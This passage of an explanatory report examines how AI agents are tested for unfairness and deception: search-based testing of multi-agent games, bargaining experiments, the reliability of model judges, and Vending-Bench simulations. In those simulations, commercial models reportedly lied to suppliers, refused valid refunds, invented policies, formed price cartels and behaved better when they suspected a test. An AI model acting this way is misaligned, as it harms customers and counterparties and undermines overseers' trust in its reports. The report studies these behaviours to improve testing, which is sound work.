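| Pursuit | QMIX | 433 | 433 (random) | 1,931 | 345% |

On average, FairTest found 221 per cent more failures than the strongest baseline. Its advantage was statistically significant over all four baselines in the results tables, although the abstract reports this for only three. In all six tests, every run of FairTest found more failures than any run of a baseline. In the pursuit game, random testing beat all three existing methods, so a search designed for other kinds of failure may be worse than random testing at finding unfairness.

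However, FairTest probably played more episodes than GMT. It found more than 18,000 failures in the foraging game, which is impossible with 18,000 episodes. Each of its three rounds has 1,500 starting episodes and three generations of 1,500 offspring, which comes to exactly 18,000 in total, so the budget apparently leaves out the 22,500 random episodes that FairTest plays first. If GMT had also played 40,500 episodes and kept finding failures at the same rate, it would have found about 1,230 and 1,660 in the navigation game, more than FairTest. FairTest would still have led in the other two games, but by much less.

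In the pursuit game with IQL, most of FairTest's advantage came from filtering the candidates, which raises a similar doubt. An unguided search found 908 failures, using all three fitness scores raised this to 1,046, and filtering raised it to 4,523. But the filter's predictor uses the agents' total rewards, which are enough to calculate Jain's index directly. For random episodes that the policy has already played, FairTest is therefore partly picking out known failures and replaying them. The predictor is more useful for spliced episodes, which the policy hasn't yet played.

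Failures in these games weren't very rare either. Random testing found them in about 0.5 per cent of navigation episodes, 2 to 5 per cent of pursuit episodes and 26 per cent of foraging episodes. Even in navigation, about 640 random runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A search is more useful for collecting many failures to study, or for finding problems too rare for random testing. These experiments didn't include any problems that rare.

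FairTest's counts also don't show how often an agent will be unfair in use. The search is designed to return to bad episodes, and its mutations can put agents in positions they would never reach on their own. Many of the failures may be near-copies, so Wang and Xie measured how much of the game's state space the failures covered. FairTest covered more than GMT in three of the six tests and less in the other three.

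### What the threshold and the index decide in advance

Wang and Xie set the threshold at 0.80 for navigation and pursuit and at 0.67 for foraging. They chose these levels after looking at random episodes, so that failures would be clearly unfair but not too common. The number of failures therefore depends partly on the threshold they chose, and comparing the totals for two games is a poor way to judge which team is fairer.

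A small change in the threshold can determine whether an episode counts as a failure. When two of three agents share the food equally and the third gets nothing, the index is 0.667, so the episode fails at a threshold of 0.67 and passes at 0.66. The index is also the same whichever agent gets nothing, so a tester should check whether the recorded failures repeatedly harm the same agent.

The choice of index determines which outcomes count as failures in the search. With a threshold of 0.70, rewards of (8, 2, 2) fail and rewards of (7, 4, 1) pass, even though the worst-off agent gets 2 in the first case and only 1 in the second. A tester who cares most about the worst-off agent should instead search for cases where that agent's reward is lowest.

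In the pursuit game, where rewards are negative distances, three predators that do equally badly get a perfect score, so FairTest could miss the worst chases.

### Testing conduct as well as shares

By searching for unequal shares, testers can find a selling agent that takes 95 per cent of the surplus, but they can't tell whether it exploited the buyer's ignorance. To find out, they have to change one thing about the sale and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

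Testers can compare the trained agent with its untrained version. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran both on the same sales, with identical reservation prices. Suppose prices vary with a standard deviation of 30 cents because of differences between sales, and 10 cents because of the models' random choices. If each version bargains over different sales, the difference between two prices has a standard deviation of √[2 × (0.30² + 0.10²)] = 0.45 dollars. If both bargain over the same sale, the variation between sales cancels out, leaving √(2 × 0.10²) = 0.14 dollars. The tester then needs only a tenth as many sales for the same precision.

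Even paired price comparisons cover only completed deals, so they leave out the losses from failed ones. In the Edinburgh study, the comparisons for the two trained sellers used 267 and 222 pairs out of about 320. The researchers also excluded a few deals priced at more than five times the buyer's limit, which they attributed to malformed offers. Excluding them keeps a few errors from distorting the average, but a real buyer might have to pay such a price, so a tester should count these deals separately.

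Swapping the agents' roles helps testers tell whether an agent gains more because it bargains harder or because its role gives it an advantage. Suppose agent A gets 80 per cent of the surplus when it sells to agent B, but only 40 per cent when it buys from B, who gets the other 60. A averages 60 per cent over the two roles, so it is the stronger bargainer. Sellers average 70 per cent, so the rules or the starting information also favour sellers.

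Some faults appear in only one role. The Edinburgh team trained one model with GRPO to play both buyer and seller, then tested it against an untrained partner. When only the buyer knew both limits, the trained model changed the price by 0.006 of the surplus as a buyer, which could easily be chance, but raised it by 0.231 as a seller. Testing it only as a buyer in that condition would have missed the change.

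A tester can also vary what the counterparty knows. The table shows how far training moved the price in the trained side's favour, as a fraction of the surplus. The trained side knew both limits in every case.

| Trained side | Method | Informed counterparty | Uninformed counterparty | Extra gain from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.306 | 0.454 | 0.148 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.287 | 0.459 | 0.172 |
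| Seller | GRPO | 0.370 | 0.345 | −0.025 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.481 | 0.472 | −0.009 |

Training apparently taught the buyers to take extra advantage of uninformed sellers. The trained sellers charged more whether or not the buyer knew the seller's limit, so telling buyers the seller's costs would do little to protect them from these sellers. The last column is a simple subtraction, so small differences in it mean little.

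How much harm a test finds also depends on how trusting the counterparty is. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested customer-service agents with simulated customers who varied in how likely they were to check what they were told. Among the 11 models that lied most, the share of conversations with a lie stayed near 38 per cent at every level of trust. But the lies succeeded about 18 per cent of the time with wary customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones. A test with only wary customers would therefore make the same agents look much less harmful.

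That study also separated lies from mistakes. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and counted lies only when it had answered correctly. They also included cases where refusing the customer was right, to check that the test didn't treat every refusal as deception. A tester could check what a bargaining agent knows in the same way, by asking for its reservation price before the sale.

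### How reliable are language models as judges of honesty?

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so researchers often give the transcripts to another language model, along with the true facts and a scoring guide. Several studies have compared such judges with people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had people and a model label deceptive acts in a social game with hidden impostors. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

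κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the model. The model's labels therefore matched a person's nearly as well as another person's did, although the second person labelled only 20 of the 96 impostors.

In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a model judge caught 89 per cent of the responses that most people considered deceptive and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of those that people considered non-deceptive. These figures leave out responses that people found unclear, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Other model judges sometimes disagreed with this one (kappa was as low as 0.39), and the paper notes that agreement between judges doesn't prove them right.

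Such error rates become a serious problem when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive. The judge would catch 89 of them but also flag about 1,130 honest ones, so 93 per cent of its flags would be false alarms. People would have to read the flagged conversations to estimate how often the agent deceives.

A judge can also miss every rare case and still have high overall agreement with a person. If a person and a judge each flag two conversations out of 100, but not the same two, they agree on 96 per cent of the conversations and kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports this pattern. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two types of violation that hardly ever happened. With so few cases, neither the high agreement nor the low kappa proves whether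 the judge is good at detecting those violations.

How a tester asks the judge to measure deception matters as well. Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations, some of them negotiations, and compared their ratings with five automatic measures:

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating of how deceptive each message is | 0.58 |
| Share of messages with false information | 0.61 |
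| Share of messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| How much the listener's beliefs changed | 0.74 |
| How much further from the truth the listener ended up | 0.79 |

The rating scale did worst. The Edinburgh study also used a scale, but with a more detailed guide and one score for a whole conversation. The best measure depends on a language model's estimate of what the listener believes, so it could still be wrong about a real customer.

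Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't report comparing their judge's scores with people's, and one of their examples suggests the judge made mistakes. A seller with a reservation price of $0.88 claimed that $0.95 was the lowest price that would cover its cost. The judge gave this claim a 1, the score for statements that are misleading but technically true, when the scoring guide seems to call for a 0.

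### When the harm is in a number

Honesty scores are a poor way to detect the kind of harm done by the trained salt seller in the Edinburgh study. Its messages stayed bland while its price exceeded the buyer's limit. The judge had the offers and both parties' limits, but its scale had no separate score for a harmful price.

The judge also didn't score sales in which both sides knew each other's limits, because there was no hidden limit to lie about. The trained sellers raised their prices in those sales too, so a report based only on honesty scores would have left out that harm.

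Software can check prices without a judge by comparing each deal's price with both reservation prices and calculating each side's share. It should also read the outcome from the sales record, because an agent may claim to have given a discount that it never applied. The judge then only has to identify false or misleading claims. In the customer-service study, the judge had to quote the false claim, and software confirmed that the agent had written it. This stops the judge from inventing evidence, although it can still misinterpret a real quotation.

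### A test plan for one bargaining agent

Suppose a shop wants to test a trained rice seller before customers use it. The tester should first write down what counts as a failure, such as a price above the buyer's limit, more than 90 per cent of the surplus for the seller, or a false claim about costs. Choosing these limits after seeing the results would make it too easy to pass the agent. The tests could then be:

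| Test | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random sales, with software checking every price | How often simulated buyers lose money or gain almost nothing | How often real buyers would, or whether the seller lied |
| The same sales with the untrained model | What training changed | Whether the untrained model was fair |
| The same agent as a buyer | Whether it bargains as hard in both roles | Whether either result is acceptable |
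| Buyers who know the going rate and buyers who don't | Whether the seller charges more for ignorance | Whether it lies to get the higher price |
| Trusting and wary buyers | Which buyers false claims work on | How trusting real customers are |
| A judge's scores, with people checking a sample | How often the messages mislead | Harm caused by the price alone |
| A search for the worst sales | Which conditions lead to harmful deals | How common those conditions are |

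People should check conversations that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. If they read 299 randomly chosen conversations that it passed and find no deception, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all the conversations it passed contain deception. Training a buyer to take as much as possible from the seller would be a useful extra test, but it would measure how easily others can exploit the seller rather than how fairly the seller treats them.

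Testers learn most by combining the results. If uninformed buyers are charged more, and neither the judge nor the human readers find a false claim, the seller is exploiting those buyers' ignorance without lying. Honesty training would probably not change its prices, but showing every buyer the going rate might.

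## Do commercial AI models exploit others when told to maximise profit?

Most shops that use a language model rent one that a developer has already trained. They give it written instructions, called a prompt, which may tell it to make as much money as possible. Training a model on a reward for profit changes its parameters, but a prompt changes only what the model reads before it acts. If a model prompted to maximise profit gains from a lie, its parameters stay the same, so the next copy starts out exactly as likely to lie as before.

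Tests of commercial models in simulated businesses therefore show how a finished model behaves under a profit goal. If two models behave differently under the same prompt, and chance can't explain it, the difference must come from how their developers built them. But the tests can't show whether a training reward caused the difference, or which one.

### A year with a vending machine

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI models in realistic business settings. A model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

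The model reads in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. Suppose a customer asks for $3 back because a snack was stale. Paying lowers the balance by $3, while refusing lowers it only if it reduces later sales. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the model treated earlier customers. If past treatment has no effect, these customers have even less power than the rice buyer, who could at least shop elsewhere next time.

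In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each is still scored on its own balance.

### Refunds that nobody reads

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs on a larger study of 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. In the study, which is a working paper, some models ran a business alone and others competed in groups of four, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*. The researchers neither told the models to break rules nor forbade it.

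Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and some invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Others agreed on prices with competitors. One group of three named its cartel the Bay Street Triumvirate, which split when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. The Harvard Gazette article calls the misconduct a "broad pattern" but doesn't give rates for refused refunds, invented policies or price-fixing, so these examples don't show how common each behaviour is.

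The researchers also charged agents for every token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes, so thinking cost money. In their reasoning logs, the agents went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most, often without review. Soltes compares this to the short-sighted shortcuts people take under pressure.

It may not have been short-sighted, though. Suppose reviewing a complaint costs c and the refund costs R:

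| Response | Change in balance |
|---|---|
| Review the complaint and pay | −c − R |
| Review the complaint and refuse | −c |
| Refuse without reading | 0 |

The token fee makes refusing every complaint without reading it the cheapest response, as long as customers can't retaliate. Without the fee, c is zero and a careful refusal costs no more than a careless one. The fee probably contributed to the shift, but the published account doesn't describe a comparison with agents that paid no fee.

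Soltes argues that the misconduct was deliberate. The reasoning logs support this in that agents connected their choices to profit before acting. The logs are weaker evidence of what caused those choices, since some pricing models in Tran and Yu's study wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

### The contest between Opus 5, Sol and Kimi

In July 2026, Andon Labs put three newer models in the Arena: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which model ran which machine, because they used human pseudonyms.

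The news site Dagens reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 for a drink and then charged $2.14. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so a one-cent difference was enough to win sales. If sellers buy drinks for $1.00 each and customers buy 30 a day, three sellers who charge $2.15 and split the sales equally each make a daily profit of $11.50. One seller charging $2.14 could take every sale and make $34.20.

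Opus 5 reportedly broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Its reasoning logs show that it tried to drain its rivals' cash by offering truces it planned to break. It also ignored valid refund requests, told suppliers about cheaper quotes that didn't exist, and offered rivals discounted stock if they followed its retail prices.

The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of exploitation. An agent that proposes more truces has more to break, and the press accounts don't give how many truces each agent made. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also helps customers by making drinks cheaper, so customers are harmed when the agreement holds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is more informative about this harm, reporting that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

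Dagens also says Opus 5 won the contest with $11,182, but that figure is its average when it ran a business alone. According to TechFeed, Sol won the contest with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi about $3,200, so Opus 5, the model that broke the most agreements, came a close second.

### Newer models lie in different ways

Andon Labs tested three more models in September 2026 and compared them with earlier ones. Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

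| Model | Average balance alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Didn't collude, but lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Didn't collude, but lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

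In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 a can for soda. After its supplier refused to sell for $1.00, it told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The second supplier matched that price, which saved Opus 35 cents a can. Whether the lie harmed the second supplier depends on the lowest price that supplier would accept. If it could profitably sell for 90 cents, the lie changed the split of the surplus but still left the supplier better off than with no sale.

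In another run, Opus multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's prices. This is harder to dismiss as a memory error, because the model's reasoning includes the calculation.

A model can also turn one act of misconduct into a routine without any training. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. An agent rereads its notes during a run, so the dishonest decision carries over into later ones.

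Astra earned the most of the five models and did not lie, so a model doesn't need to lie to do well in this test. Lying may still increase earnings for the models that do it. Because the five models differ in many other skills, measuring that effect would require comparing the same model with and without lying.

The Claude models haven't become steadily better or worse. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised bottled water to $3, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. The model also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. The chocolate sales fit the definition of exploitative behaviour more closely than any other conduct in these tests, because the high price depended on the buyers' lack of alternatives.

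Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found no other deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. But it was easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It did much better at a lower reasoning setting, so its better conduct may not be what made it a worse trader. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled its working memory and made it forget things.

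Claude Fable 5 partly reversed the improvement. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of them were about coordination, so some of the difference comes from its communicating more with rivals.

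Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave when their training environments reward it. This is plausible, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues made a model's bargaining harsher and less honest by rewarding profit alone. But the vending tests compare finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they can't confirm this explanation.

### Did the models believe that anyone could be hurt?

Fable 5 considered withholding a payment, reasoning that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that treats customers as fictional may cheat them without being willing to cheat a real person. Yet the same model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the run considered proposing it under another name. It seems to have used the simulation as an excuse, even though it had already rejected that excuse when discussing price-fixing.

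Models can also behave better when they are aware of being tested. Opus 4.8 refused to join one cartel because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs found that it usually seemed to refuse misconduct because it was concerned about consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. An agent that behaves well because it expects a penalty may behave worse in a real business where it expects none.

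Leaving out the runs where a model mentions being tested may still leave runs where it recognised the test without writing so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges this possibility and used a similar filter when choosing case studies for its own simulated audits.

### How much of the conduct comes from the set-up?

A model told that its final balance is the only measure of success has little reason to think its employer cares about refunds. An instruction to run a profitable business that keeps its customers would be closer to what most owners want. Andon Labs went further in an earlier Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview and threatened to shut down underperforming agents, according to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety documentation.

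Similar problems appear outside vending machines. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction. Nobody told them to collude, but their prompt gave them a single goal, maximum profit, and described each agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled elsewhere. A model could reasonably read that as an instruction to leave legal questions to someone else.

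Some of the simulated suppliers in the vending tests quote unreasonable prices or try to change the terms of a deal, so a model that bluffs them may be responding to a market where bluffing is normal. This is a weaker excuse for refusing refunds, because a customer with a faulty snack hasn't tried to cheat anyone.

People might also lie to suppliers if they played the same game for money, but the vending studies didn't measure whether they would. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's average, but this doesn't show how honestly a person would earn it.

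### Real shops have had the opposite problem

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The prompt excerpt in Anthropic's *Project Vend* contains the same instruction as the later simulation's prompt, to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". But the shop lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts that the model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and didn't recognise that customers were exploiting its pricing.

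A later trial at the Wall Street Journal ended similarly. The agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism reports that these purchases ruined the business.

Models told to maximise profit were therefore generous in real shops but lied and formed cartels in simulations. This contrast doesn't show that real customers make a model behave better, because the real shops used older models and their customers enjoyed testing an AI shopkeeper. But in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation".

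A newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, may eventually provide better evidence. In it, models invent their own businesses and compete for profit in the real world. So far, many of the businesses on display have sold almost nothing, so they have had little opportunity to mistreat customers. One that prints funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

### Rules, oversight and the developers' response

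The July contest let agents complain to management about each other, but nobody enforced anything. Every complaint received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Rivals sent many complaints about Opus 5. Under the earlier deterrence condition, the chance of a penalty was zero, so no threatened penalty could have made honesty more profitable.

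A clear rule might have helped. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent could report it and found nothing in the rules against coordinating prices. It then joined and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It declined a similar plan that it thought probably broke the rules. These two moments in the model's reasoning are not a controlled comparison, but they fit Garra's finding that a warning about monitoring lowered prices between two pricing agents.

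Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful. But the model may simply be averse to fraud, and one type of refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A better experiment would keep the model fixed and change one condition at a time. One group would get the usual prompt, a second would also be told to pay valid refunds and quote true prices, and a third would face a manager who checks complaints and deducts penalties from the balance. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the model follows an explicit rule that costs it money. The third would show whether enforcement changes its behaviour further.

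In a real company, that manager would probably be a person. Soltes suggests holding managers responsible for the agents they oversee, but points out in the Harvard Gazette article that much of the promised efficiency disappears if someone has to check every decision.

Developers have mostly used these results to compare their products. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised GPT-5.5's win over Claude Opus 4.7, contrasting GPT-5.5's clean tactics with Claude's lies and refusal to give refunds (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Five months later, GPT-6 Sol became the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

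Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, TechFeed reports. The announcement came before press coverage of the contest, so it wasn't a reply. Both findings could be true, because a model may rarely deceive across a broad set of tests but do so often when its only goal is to increase a bank balance. Anthropic has since seen similar conduct in its own experiment. Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that the company's test of how well AI agents cooperate led to price-fixing and sabotage.
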